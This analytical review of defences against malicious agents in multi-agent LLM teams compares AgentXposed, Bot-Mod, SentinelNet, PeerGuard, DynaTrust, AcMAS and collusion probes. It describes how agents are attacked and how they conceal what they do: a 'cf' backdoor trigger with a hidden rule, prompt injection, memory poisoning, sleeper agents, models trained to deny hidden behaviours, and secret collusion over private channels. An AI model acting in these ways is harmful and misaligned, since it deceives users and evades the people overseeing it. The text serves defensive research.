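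Centralised teams had no such advantage on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fixation lowered their scores by 14 points and those of decentralised teams by 12.

Xie and colleagues also warn that a centralised team may become highly vulnerable if the attacker is the coordinator. They placed the attacker at random and give no separate results for those runs, so the warning is based on reasoning. It is easy to believe, because the coordinator in their centralised coding team plans, writes and revises the program, while the other agents only analyse and comment. A malicious coordinator would control nearly everything the user receives.

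### The trade-off between subtlety and disruption

Xie and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off, because more damaging behaviour is easier to detect. Their MMLU results mostly support this. In decentralised and centralised teams, the four behaviours rank in the same order by accuracy lost as by F1. In layered teams, only fake injection and reframing swap places.

If the trade-off holds generally, it supports output-only detection, since the agents it misses would tend to be those that do the least harm. But the evidence covers only four attacks on one kind of task. When decentralised teams wrote programs, reframing lowered accuracy by 33 points, while fixation lowered it by only 10. Xie and colleagues didn't test detection on those conversations, so it is unknown whether reframing also becomes easier to catch when it does more harm.

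The trade-off also depends on whether extra token use counts as damage. Execution delay barely affected accuracy on MMLU, but it increased token use by 68% in decentralised teams, 53% in layered ones and 33% in centralised ones. Delay is the most effective of the four behaviours for an attacker who wants to raise running costs, and it is also the hardest to detect.

That result is better evidence about personality scores than about outputs in general. If an agent writes far more than its role requires, counting each agent's tokens might catch it more reliably than six trait scores. Xie and colleagues recorded token use by role but did not try it as a detector. Similarly, searching a package index would show that a software library recommended by an agent does not exist, without assessing the agent's character.

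### Agents that are malicious from the start

A method that measures changes in an agent's behaviour needs a baseline from before the agent was corrupted. If an attacker has corrupted the coder before its first message, the judge will build the baseline from malicious behaviour. A coder that scores 5 for honesty at the start and 5 throughout has a deviation of zero on that dimension, however much harm it does. This is a serious gap, because the malicious agents in the experiments had their covert roles from the beginning.

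AgentXposed could get around the problem in three ways. It can use information from outside the conversation, such as a role description or a record of earlier work. It can also compare an agent with its teammates, or rely on the questions to produce a change that ordinary conversation did not.

A worked example in the paper's appendix uses the second and third of these. A team discussed a history question whose correct answer was the Battle of Badr, and one agent kept arguing for the Battle of Uhud. The system had given this agent a neutral profile at the start, so its first message could not distort the baseline. The judge then lowered its scores for honesty-humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The questioning began because the agent's weighted score differed too much from the team's average. This rule differs from the published formula.

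Starting from a neutral profile avoids the contaminated baseline, but the score then becomes a judgement of how bad an agent seems, and an honest agent with an unusual style may already be far from neutral. Comparing agents with their team has a similar problem, because a detector that treats disagreement with the group as suspicious could silence the agent best placed to correct it. Decentralised teams with no attacker still got 15% of the MMLU questions wrong, and a lone dissenter may have been right on some of those.

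Role descriptions can help the judge, but some deployments hide them. The judge then has to rely more on early messages, which a malicious agent controls.

Honest agents can also move away from a good baseline. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues gave seven language models personas with different levels of ADHD traits and followed them through 18-turn conversations. The models' self-descriptions stayed stable, but the personas tended to fade in observers' ratings. In a long task, AgentXposed might mistake this kind of drift for a change of intention. The result also favours watching behaviour over using questionnaires, since the models' self-descriptions did not reflect the change in their writing.

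### What a personality score measures

Each score is one language model's impression of another's writing, and studies of human subjects give reason for caution about such impressions. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews with people who had also completed a short personality test. The models gave consistent scores when they rated the same transcripts again, but those scores never correlated above 0.27 with people's own answers. Other researchers have had slightly better results with written text, and *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40.

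AgentXposed can work even if its scores measure personality poorly, as long as they change when an agent acts maliciously and stay fairly stable when it doesn't. Consistent repeated ratings help with this, but an agent's role and style can also change the scores.

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 agents talk as chat partners, shop assistants or customers. Even when the prompt specified no personality, the judge rated the agents as more conscientious in the shop and more open in casual chat. A coding agent that moves from discussing ideas to reporting test results might shift in the same way while remaining loyal.

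The scores also depend on which model does the judging. When Nagao and colleagues had a second model rate the English conversations, its scores correlated with the first model's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. They used the Big Five, which doesn't include honesty-humility, so their study doesn't show how well judges agree on that trait.

A threshold of 1 on a ten-point scale leaves little room for this sort of noise. In the example above, the coder's deviations totalled 7. If the judge had rated its openness one point lower, the total would have been 6, too low to trigger an alarm. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes numerical scores from language-model judges as unreliable at fine resolution, so it uses its own judge only to sort material into three broad groups.

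### The dispute over the Reid technique

The questioning matters a great deal because the scores are noisy and the baseline may be contaminated. Researchers who study police interviews strongly object to the Reid method, which Xie and colleagues borrowed. Reid interrogators assume guilt from the start and try to obtain a confession, partly by rejecting denials and suggesting excuses that make the offence seem less serious.

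*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty. It treats the Reid technique as the leading example of the accusatorial approach. The odds that an innocent person would confess were about three times as high under accusatorial questioning as under direct questioning. If 10% of innocent people confessed under direct questioning, about 25% would confess under accusatorial questioning.

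They also compared accusatorial questioning with information-gathering interviews, in which the interviewer builds rapport and asks for a full account. The odds of a false confession were 4.4 times as high under the accusatorial approach, although the plausible range was wide, from 1.8 to 11. The accusatorial approach also seemed to produce fewer true confessions, but that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the experiments used college students accused of mock offences, so the size of the effect in real police work is less certain.

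John E. Reid and Associates, the company that teaches the technique, rejects the criticism. In *Fallacy of Defense Attorney Claims that the Reid Technique Causes False Confessions* (2025), it says courts have found that the technique does not cause false confessions when investigators apply it properly. The company tells investigators to avoid very long interrogations, check alibis beforehand and verify the details of any confession afterwards. The company argues from correct practice and court rulings, while the experiments measured the effects of accusatorial tactics, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. AgentXposed uses several of the disputed tactics, but Xie and colleagues describe no step for verifying what an agent admits.

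Language models don't fear prison or get tired, so it isn't obvious that any of this carries over to them, but they can confess falsely. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked ordinary models whether they had hidden behaviours such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to behaviours that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, depending on the behaviour. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The questions were plain, so the results don't show what added pressure would do, but they suggest that the risk depends heavily on the model.

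Models can also hide a behaviour and deny it under direct questioning. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to do this, and the models denied the behaviour even while their private reasoning acknowledged it. AgentXposed can still flag an agent that never confesses, because it scores how an agent answers as well as any admission. But an honest agent that becomes defensive or apologetic when accused may therefore raise its own deviation score.

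### An independent test of the questioning

In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AgentXposed alongside their own detector, Bot-Mod, in a setting modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They gave agents hidden aims, such as promoting a product, pushing a political view or getting others to reveal passwords, and had them write posts and comments. They ran AgentXposed with its published prompts and three questions, and flagged an agent if its average deviation exceeded 1 at any point. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o.

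The table shows results for communities that the researchers had used to tune Bot-Mod and for communities that were new to it.

| Method | Recall, familiar | False-positive rate, familiar | Recall, new | False-positive rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the post, no questions | 50% | 6% | 54% | 9% |
| AgentXposed | 47% | 24% | 48% | 25% |
| Bot-Mod | 67% | 9% | 58% | 7% |

AgentXposed caught slightly fewer malicious agents than a judge that read the post once, and it flagged roughly three to four times as many honest ones. The test put AgentXposed at a disadvantage in some ways, because the baseline came from a single post or comment and there were no teammates for comparison. It did better on simulated LinkedIn conversations in which a fake recruiter or journalist tried to extract private information. Its F1 there was 0.795, compared with 0.771 for the single reading and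 0.867 for Bot-Mod.

AgentXposed's results also depended on the judge. In the familiar communities, its combined score for detecting malicious agents and identifying their aims was 0.50 with Qwen3-8B and 0.52 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.06 with Mistral 7B. A fixed threshold of 1 is evidently not equally strict for every judge.

Bot-Mod is also an output-only detector, but it doesn't use personality scores. It first uses the post to assign a probability to each of five possible aims, four malicious and one innocent. It then asks the agent up to three questions. In one, it asks something unexpected about how the agent went about its work. In another, it asks for details that a moderator could check. In the last, it makes a confident claim about the agent's real purpose and invites the agent to correct it.

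For each answer, the moderator's own language model calculates how likely an agent with each aim would be to write those words. Bot-Mod updates the probability of aim *t* after answer *k* by

$$P_k(t) \propto P_{k-1}(t)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,[\bar{\ell}_k(t)-\mu_{q_k}(t)]\big)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}_k(t)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token if the agent had aim *t*, and $\mu_{q_k}(t)$ is the usual value for answers to that type of question. The constant β, which Al-Lawati and colleagues set to 15.4, controls how much weight an answer gets.

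In a simplified case with two possible aims, suppose that, based on the post, the chance of hidden advertising is 30% and the chance of honest participation is 70%. Suppose also that advertising explains the answer better by 0.1 per token. This multiplies the odds of advertising by $e^{1.54}$, or about 4.7, and raises its probability from 30% to 67%. The moderator needs token probabilities from its own model but no access to the suspect's model.

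Al-Lawati and colleagues also changed the questions while keeping Bot-Mod's way of scoring the answers. In the familiar communities, Bot-Mod's combined score was 0.610 with no questions, 0.736 with its own questions, 0.638 with Reid-style questions like those AgentXposed writes, and 0.637 with random questions. Questioning an agent can therefore reveal much that its messages do not, but the Reid-style questions contributed very little in this test.

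Bot-Mod's weakness is its fixed list of aims. It assigns any malicious purpose outside the list to whichever aim fits best. An agent planted to waste tokens, for example, would not clearly match any of the four malicious aims.

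## The case for agents that check one another

AgentXposed and Bot-Mod each depend on one judge. If that judge is wrong, or an attacker takes control of it, the agents have no second opinion. A peer detector runs inside one agent and decides only which other agents that one should listen to.

Suppose three companies each contribute an agent to a joint project, and none wants a rival's supervisor to read its prompts or decide who may take part. With peer detection, they don't need to agree on a supervisor. Each company puts a detector in its own agent and chooses how strict to make it. An attacker who captures one detector gains influence over only one agent. If a fourth company joins, it can bring its own detector, so the capacity for checking grows with the group. Laws and colleagues study groups of this kind, in which nobody sees the whole task or has the authority to make every agent behave.

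This argument is about trust and ownership, and it doesn't imply that peers spot malicious agents better than a central detector does. They might well be worse at it if each sees only part of the system. Yet the peer detector SentinelNet identified malicious agents far more accurately than two rival defences.

### How SentinelNet learns to score a reply

Feng and Pan had few records of real attacks to learn from, so they simulated some. Groups of five agents debated questions with known answers while one or two of them tried to mislead the others. The attackers used persuasive rhetoric, exploited the pattern of links between agents, and tampered with messages in transit. The debates produced over 100,000 training pairs.

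Each training example contains the question, a summary of the debate so far, a good reply, a bad reply and a reference answer. In one example, a passage about lightning says it kills an average of one person a day in the United States. The agents have to find the false statement among four. The good reply picks "Swimming during a thunderstorm is a good idea". The bad reply picks the statement about deaths, on the grounds that an average of one a day doesn't mean somebody dies every day.

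The scorer is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, which Feng and Pan trained to give each reply a number *R*. The main part of the training objective is a ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(c, r^{+}) - R(c, r^{-})\big)\right]$$

Here *c* is the question and the debate so far, $r^{+}$ is the good reply and $r^{-}$ the bad one. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference between their scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the two replies get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the good reply is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is two points behind. Training reduces the average loss, so the scorer learns to give good replies higher scores than bad ones.

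This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so no particular value means "malicious". A score of 0.4 might be the best in one debate and the worst in another.

Feng and Pan add a second term of the same form, with the reference answer in place of the bad reply. They say this term keeps the scorer grounded in facts. But as written, it rewards the scorer for rating an agent's good reply above the reference answer, and it is unclear why that would help.

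The labels depend on whether an answer was right, so the scorer learns to recognise bad answers more than bad intentions. An honest agent that misreads the lightning passage looks the same to the scorer as a saboteur, and an agent that wastes tokens but gets the answer right would probably score well.

### One round with eight agents

During a debate, each protected agent, or sentinel, scores every reply in the round. It adds the *k* lowest-scoring agents to its private blacklist and writes its next reply using only the remaining agents' replies. The blacklist carries over between rounds, and the procedure has no step for removing an agent from it.

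Suppose *k* is 3 and the sentinel is agent 1. The table gives its scores for two debates, one in which agents 6, 7 and 8 are attackers and one in which every agent is honest.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 6–8 malicious | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| All agents honest | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

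In the first debate, the sentinel blacklists agents 8, 7 and 5, which are two of the three attackers and one honest agent that argued badly. Agent 6, the most convincing attacker, can still communicate with the sentinel. The sentinel is nevertheless better off, because the remaining agents are four honest ones, including itself, and one attacker, compared with five and three before. If agent 6 falls into the bottom three in the next round, the sentinel will blacklist it too.

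In the second debate, the sentinel blacklists agents 5, 8 and 7, all of them honest. The false-positive rate is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, and a better scorer couldn't reduce it because the rule requires the sentinel to blacklist three agents. If three different agents rank last in the next round, the sentinel will be ignoring six of the eight.

### What the tests found

When Feng and Pan tested SentinelNet, each group had five honest agents running on Qwen2.5-72B and three attackers running on the larger Qwen3-235B. The scorer had been trained on three of the six attacks, but not on prompt injection, the PsySafe attack, or AutoInject, which adapts its misleading content to what the other agents write. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, medicine, law and resistance to popular falsehoods.

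SentinelNet classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the benchmark. The graph detector G-Safeguard classified 68% to 73% correctly, and the defence AgentSafe 74% to 79%. SentinelNet wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones.

In their abstract, however, Feng and Pan put detection at close to 100% within two debate rounds. They don't explain the difference between the two figures, but one possible explanation is that the blacklist grows with each round. If a sentinel misses 9% to 14% of attackers in each round, and its misses are independent, only 1% to 2% will escape it twice. If its false alarms are also independent, the share of honest agents on the blacklist would rise from 8–13% after one round to 15–24% after two. They don't state which round their error rates describe, so the near-perfect detection may come with many more false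 alarms.

The paper doesn't give the value of *k* either. The error rates imply that a sentinel flagged between 3.0 and 3.4 agents per debate on average, which would fit a *k* of 3. There were exactly three attackers, so the defence may have benefited from a setting that matched the number of attackers, which a real operator would not know. The paper reports false-positive rates only for debates that contained attackers.

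The defence helped the groups reach the right answer. By the third round, they answered 90% to 94% of questions correctly under the familiar attacks and 83% to 88% under the new ones, compared with 97% to 98% when nobody attacked. According to the abstract, SentinelNet recovers 95% of the system's accuracy. That is about right for the familiar attacks but too high for the new ones, where the groups reached 85% to 91% of their normal accuracy. Feng and Pan believe the new attacks were stronger, and they may be right. But they give detection rates by benchmark, not by attack, so it is unknown how well the scorer recognised unfamiliar attackers.

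### Training may explain the lead

Feng and Pan trained SentinelNet on half of the attacks in the test, using questions from four of the six benchmarks. They don't say whether they gave G-Safeguard the same training. In one place they describe AgentSafe as a way of managing information in layers, and in another as a set of safety guidelines in the agents' prompts. Neither description explains how AgentSafe was supposed to classify agents as malicious.

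SentinelNet's main advantage was more likely familiarity with the attacks than with the questions, since it did best on the medical benchmark, which it hadn't trained on, and worst on the common-sense one, which it had. Feng and Pan conclude from the comparison that targeted adversarial training is the key to better defences.

Decentralisation is unlikely to explain the sentinels' detection accuracy. In the first round, every sentinel runs the same scorer on the same replies, so they should all produce the same blacklist. One central copy of the scorer could produce that list and send it to every agent, with the same detection accuracy. The sentinels also share the same blind spots, so eight of them don't provide eight independent checks. Their blacklists can differ in later rounds, when each sentinel's summary of the debate leaves out the agents it has already dropped, but Feng and Pan don't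 measure whether this helps.

Decentralisation should help when an attacker disables a detector, but the experiments didn't cover that case. Each sentinel also needs to see the full debate, which a company might not want to show to every other participant. Training requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find for tasks like drafting a contract or planning a trip.

The checking workload also grows faster than the number of agents. Eight sentinels scoring eight replies make 64 judgements a round, and 80 sentinels scoring 80 replies make 6,400. Each new agent adds a detector but also gives every existing detector more to read, so the capacity for checking grows less than it seems to. In the tests the delay was only about 5%, and Feng and Pan consider the overhead manageable for small groups.

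In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a method that uses no attack training. Each agent uses its own model to estimate whether its neighbours' answers are correct. It then drops at most *F* neighbours, and only those that score below its own answer. If all the agents are honest and equally convincing, no agent has to drop any neighbours. The best-scoring agent might still drop a few honest neighbours, but the rule doesn't force every agent to do so. Agents see only their neighbours' replies, and Lee and colleagues show how densely the network must be linked to stay connected after every agent has dropped *F* neighbours.

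In a test on competition mathematics, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers that gave wrong answers with total confidence. The honest agents' majority answer was right 93.3% of the time with the method, compared with 10% under an older method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. Peers can evidently filter out some attackers without having seen the attack before.

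The same honest agents, however, had answered every question correctly before they talked to anyone, so the filter only limited the damage done by the conversation. Weaker models did benefit. On another set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of small honest models rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and that of their stronger teammates from 68% to 71% or 72%. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers, not the share of attackers caught, so their results can't be compared with SentinelNet's. The attackers also used only one simple tactic.

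Both filters work by hiding messages. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), which tested Lee and colleagues' rule against a persuasive insider in a debate, notes that such a filter controls what an agent sees but not what it answers. An agent that has already accepted a false claim can keep repeating it after the source is gone.

### Checking whether the reasoning fits the answer

*PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) uses peers more narrowly, to look for backdoors, and needs no training or ranking. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an agent misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. In the paper's scenario, a company that supplies prompts or access to a model secretly instructs the agent to answer C if a multiple-choice question contains the letters "cf", and to hide this rule. The agent behaves normally on questions without the trigger.

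This attack worked on more than 90% of triggered questions. But the rule changed only the final answer and left the reasoning intact. One agent was asked what force keeps the planets in orbit around the Sun. It explained that gravity does, dismissed the other options, said the best answer was A, and then answered C, "electrical".

PeerGuard takes advantage of this in a debate between two agents:

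- Both agents answer the question by following a template that makes them consider each option in turn before choosing.
- Each agent reads the other's reply, says whether it agrees, and checks whether the reasoning supports the final answer. A contradiction counts as a sign of a backdoor.
- Each agent revises its own answer in the light of the other's comments.

Fan and Li compared their template with two simpler ways of getting agents to reason. ZS-CoT tells agents to think step by step, and Auto-CoT shows them automatically generated examples. The table gives the share of triggered questions on which the check exposed the backdoor when one of two GPT-4o agents had it.

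| Reasoning instructions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common sense (CSQA) | Science, easy (ARC) | Science, hard (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | 20% | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| ZS-CoT | 58% | 39% | 55% | 71% |
| PeerGuard's template | 80% | 86% | 95% | 91% |

Across all settings, including those with Llama 3 70B, PeerGuard caught 77% to 97% of triggered answers and raised false alarms on at most 8.4% of questions without a trigger. With two clean agents, the false alarm rate was about 7% or lower. PeerGuard judges each reply separately, so unlike SentinelNet, it can find that no agent is at fault.

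Checking worked just as well when both agents had the backdoor, because the hidden rule covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't apply when an agent is asked whether the other's reasoning supports its answer. Fan and Li conclude that a compromised agent can still serve as a checker. That is true of their attack, but an attacker who controls the prompt could easily add an instruction to approve whatever the other agent writes.

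The results are better evidence for making agents show their reasoning than for having peers read it. The differences in the table come from the reasoning instructions, and a central checker could compare the reasoning with the answer just as easily. PeerGuard catches only attackers that contradict themselves. The agent that recommended a nonexistent software library argued for it consistently, so PeerGuard would miss it.

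Fan and Li tested one trigger, on multiple-choice questions, with two agents. They say the method extends to larger groups in which every agent checks every other agent, but they don't specify how to settle disagreements among the checkers.

### Trust that builds up over time

SentinelNet and PeerGuard can both penalise an agent for a single lapse, even though language models often make honest mistakes. A trust score can allow for occasional mistakes while still counting repeated bad behaviour against an agent. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed such a score in *DynaTrust* to catch sleeper agents, which behave well until triggered.

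In DynaTrust, a small model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another and lets the clearly harmless ones through. For the rest, the system picks a jury of agents with suitable expertise and good trust scores. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block. The system then weights juror *j*'s vote by its trust $T_j$ and confidence $C_j$:

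$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\sum_j D_j T_j C_j}{\sum_j T_j C_j}$$

where $D_j$ is 1 for a vote to block and 0 otherwise. Suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 and confidence of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. Their votes weigh 0.855, 0.54 and 0.45. If the first and third vote to block, the risk is 1.305/1.845, or 71%.

The verdict changes the sender's trust score, which depends on two running totals. In simplified form, a safe instruction adds 1 to α, and an unsafe one adds a penalty Ψ to β. Trust is

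$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

and the system isolates an agent whose trust falls below 0.3. (The full version gives both kinds of evidence more weight in critical tasks.)

Li and colleagues want the penalty Ψ to be much larger than 1, so that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Suppose the penalty is 10. If the coder in the invoice team has sent 30 safe instructions, one unsafe instruction lowers its trust from 1 to 30/40, or 0.75, and it takes eight to bring its trust below 0.3 and isolate it. If the coder has sent 300 safe instructions, the first unsafe one lowers its trust only to 0.97, and it takes 71 to isolate it. Old safe instructions never stop counting in the formula, so a sleeper agent that behaves well for long enough can send many unsafe instructions before it is isolated. The jury can still block each of them.

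Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming teams in four agent frameworks, with five models. They included one attack for every five ordinary programming tasks. The false-positive rate here is the share of ordinary tasks that the system flagged as malicious.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
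| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

DynaTrust stopped almost as many attacks as the strict rule and barely reduced the amount of work the team finished. AgentShield, an earlier defence that also spreads the auditing over several agents, stopped 48.7% of attacks. Part of DynaTrust's success came from its trust history. With only that removed, it stopped 75–88% of attacks, depending on the framework and model, compared with 85–99% for the full system. False positives rose from 1–4% to 4–11%.

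In a longer run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the system isolated the sleeper agent at turn 69 and started a replacement with the same role and an empty memory. This works if the attacker corrupted the agent's memory, but the replacement inherits any malicious instructions in the role description.

DynaTrust needs mostly honest jurors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It also relies on a central coordinator to choose the jury, keep the scores and isolate agents, so everyone has to trust that coordinator even though the jurors are peers. Li and colleagues plan to remove the coordinator in future work.

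Other systems also manage trust scores centrally. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system's owner sets each agent's starting trust by squaring its accuracy on practice questions, so an agent that gets 80% right starts at 0.64. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one aggregator to combine the agents' answers. The aggregator checks the quality of each current answer as well as the agent's record, because three attackers with excellent records could otherwise outvote seven honest agents. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. With three attackers among ten agents, MiniRep got 62% of competition mathematics problems right, compared with 54% for the best alternative. On programming tasks, its lead was only 0.2 points.

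An individual agent can keep its own record of whom to trust, which is closer to the original idea of peer detection. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent first sees its peers' answers from earlier rounds and is asked to describe how reliable each peer is. It sees the new question and the new answers only after that. Leading models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. When one peer was honest and three gave subtly wrong arguments, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 84% to 98%.

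Zhou and colleagues then switched the peers' behaviour, so that the one with the good record gave a wrong answer and one with a bad record gave the right one. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. An agent's good record can also mislead when the agent moves to work it is bad at. *AgentReputation* (2026) therefore recommends keeping separate scores for different kinds of task, so that a good record in debugging doesn't count as evidence of skill in security auditing.

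## Does access to a model's internals improve detection?

Xu and colleagues give an example of an attack that is hard to detect from text. A team of agents is asked whether hertz measure pitch, and the correct answer is yes. In planted notes, the attacker claims that pitch also depends on context, harmonics and the individual listener. An agent that repeats these claims and answers "no" sounds reasonable, and its system prompt may contain nothing malicious. Xu and colleagues argue that the misleading material still changes how the model processes the question, and that this change can be detected in its activations before it appears in its text.

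If they are right, an operator who can read activations should catch attackers who can't be detected from messages alone. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that activations can reveal an instruction that an agent's messages conceal. They are much less reliable at showing whether the agent chose to follow it.

### How an activation detector works

AcMAS, their detector, compares the last-layer activation behind each response with a normal prototype built from honest runs. An activation can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. AcMAS scales each arrow from the honest runs to length 1 and averages them to get the prototype:

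$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}$$

When an agent later produces a response with activation *h*, its divergence from the prototype is

$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The divergence is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

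Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two honest responses gave (4, 3) and (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, these are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the prototype is (0.7, 0.7). A new response at (5, 12) is 22 degrees from the prototype and has a divergence of 0.08, so it passes. A response at (0, 2) is 45 degrees away and has a divergence of 0.29, so AcMAS flags the agent.

If a system works in rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each one, using the agents it has just judged honest; otherwise the prototype stays fixed. Each language model needs its own prototype because activations from different models aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues tested only teams whose agents all ran on the same model.

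### AcMAS against detectors that read messages

The tests used five sets of tasks and covered misleading prompts, manipulated tool results and poisoned memories. Between 0% and 40% of the agents were compromised. The main competitors were G-Safeguard (the graph detector described earlier) and BlindGuard (a similar detector that learns without labelled attacks). The table gives averages over the five sets of tasks, with all agents running on GPT-OSS-20B.

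| Detector | Recall, with rounds | False-positive rate, with rounds | F1, with rounds | Recall, no rounds | False-positive rate, no rounds | F1, no rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 94% | 5% | 0.94 | 93% | 6% | 0.93 |
| G-Safeguard | 80% | 23% | 0.71 | 51% | 48% | 0.43 |
| BlindGuard | 61% | 33% | 0.56 | 39% | 55% | 0.33 |

Xu and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and teams of 8 to 80 agents. They report F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97 across these variations. F1 stayed above 0.90 until attackers had compromised about half the team.

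Graph detectors learn how influence spreads from one round to the next, so, as expected, they do badly when there are no rounds. AcMAS avoids this problem by judging each agent separately. A text detector that judged each message separately would avoid it too, so the large gap in the right half of the table is little indication of whether messages lack evidence.

The left half is a better comparison, but it also has problems. G-Safeguard learned from labelled attacks, while AcMAS built its prototype from 100 honest runs and used labelled attacks only to choose its thresholds. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the detectors had the same training examples, or whether they tuned the competitors' thresholds the same way.

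The thresholds may matter a lot. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious agent higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With rounds, G-Safeguard's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.94, compared with about 0.99 for AcMAS. G-Safeguard evidently ranked the agents quite well but flagged too many honest ones, and a stricter threshold might have closed part of the gap.

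None of the methods compared with AcMAS was a language model reading the messages. AcMAS may also have identified the attackers from their different instructions, without detecting any corrupted reasoning. In the memory attack, the honest agents' system prompt tells them to discuss the question with the others, while the attackers' prompt tells them to use the supplied material and convince the others.

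A change of task can also cause false alarms. When Xu and colleagues built the prototype from common-sense questions and then gave the agents tasks that required tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. It still flagged them all after 100 honest runs of the new tasks were added to the 100 old runs. With 300 new runs, the false-positive rate fell to 7%. They say it is quicker to replace the old prototype, since a new one needs only 50 to 100 runs. Both fixes require runs of the new task, so if a team of agents that handles invoices started booking travel, AcMAS might flag every agent on the first day.

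### Correcting an agent instead of removing it

AcMAS replaces a flagged agent's activation *h* with a corrected one:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12}\right)$$

The correction is stronger when the activation is further from the prototype. In the two-number example, the flagged response at (0, 2) gets a λ of about 0.75, which moves it to roughly (0.53, 1.02), only 18 degrees from the prototype.

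Teams with AcMAS produced a final answer, right or wrong, on 98% of tasks (97% in the paper's introduction), compared with 83% when G-Safeguard isolated the agents it flagged. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time with AcMAS, 13% with G-Safeguard and 88% with no defence. Accuracy followed the same pattern. On common-sense questions, teams scored 98.9% when there was no attack. Under attack, they scored 16.1% with no defence, 78.9% with G-Safeguard and 98.6% with AcMAS.

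One experiment used HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several steps, with five specialised agents handling one step each. When AcMAS isolated the agents it flagged, completion fell from 98% to 68% and attack success rose from 5% to 15%. G-Safeguard had the same completion and attack rates, although it was much worse at telling attackers from honest agents. AcMAS's more accurate detection gave it an advantage on this task only when it used correction instead of isolation.

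The reason correction works so well is less clear. In one example, an agent's memory contains the false claim that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, and after the correction the team gives the right country, South Africa. Correction doesn't delete the false note or look up the birthplace, so the model presumably relies on what it learned in training. That wouldn't help the invoice team if an attacker changed a total in the coder's memory, because the true figure wasn't in the model's training data.

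### Probes that look for collusion

AcMAS learns only what normal activations look like, whereas a probe is a small classifier that learns from both honest and malicious activations. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues used probes to find agents that secretly work together (*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, 2026).

Rose and colleagues set up committees of four agents that discuss a decision and vote, for example on which of two patients should get a liver. In half of the runs, two members have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. The 50 scenarios cover 17 subject areas. The researchers discarded collusion runs in which the pair didn't follow through, which left 36.

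The probe turns each agent's activation into one suspicion score, and the detector then combines the four scores. The simplest of their five methods takes the highest. Another compares the two most suspicious agents with the other two:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)$$

Scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a value of 1.6, which suggests a pair working together. If all four agents score 1.8, the value is 0, even though every score is high. This helps when a topic makes the whole committee look suspicious, but the formula assumes that exactly two agents are colluding.

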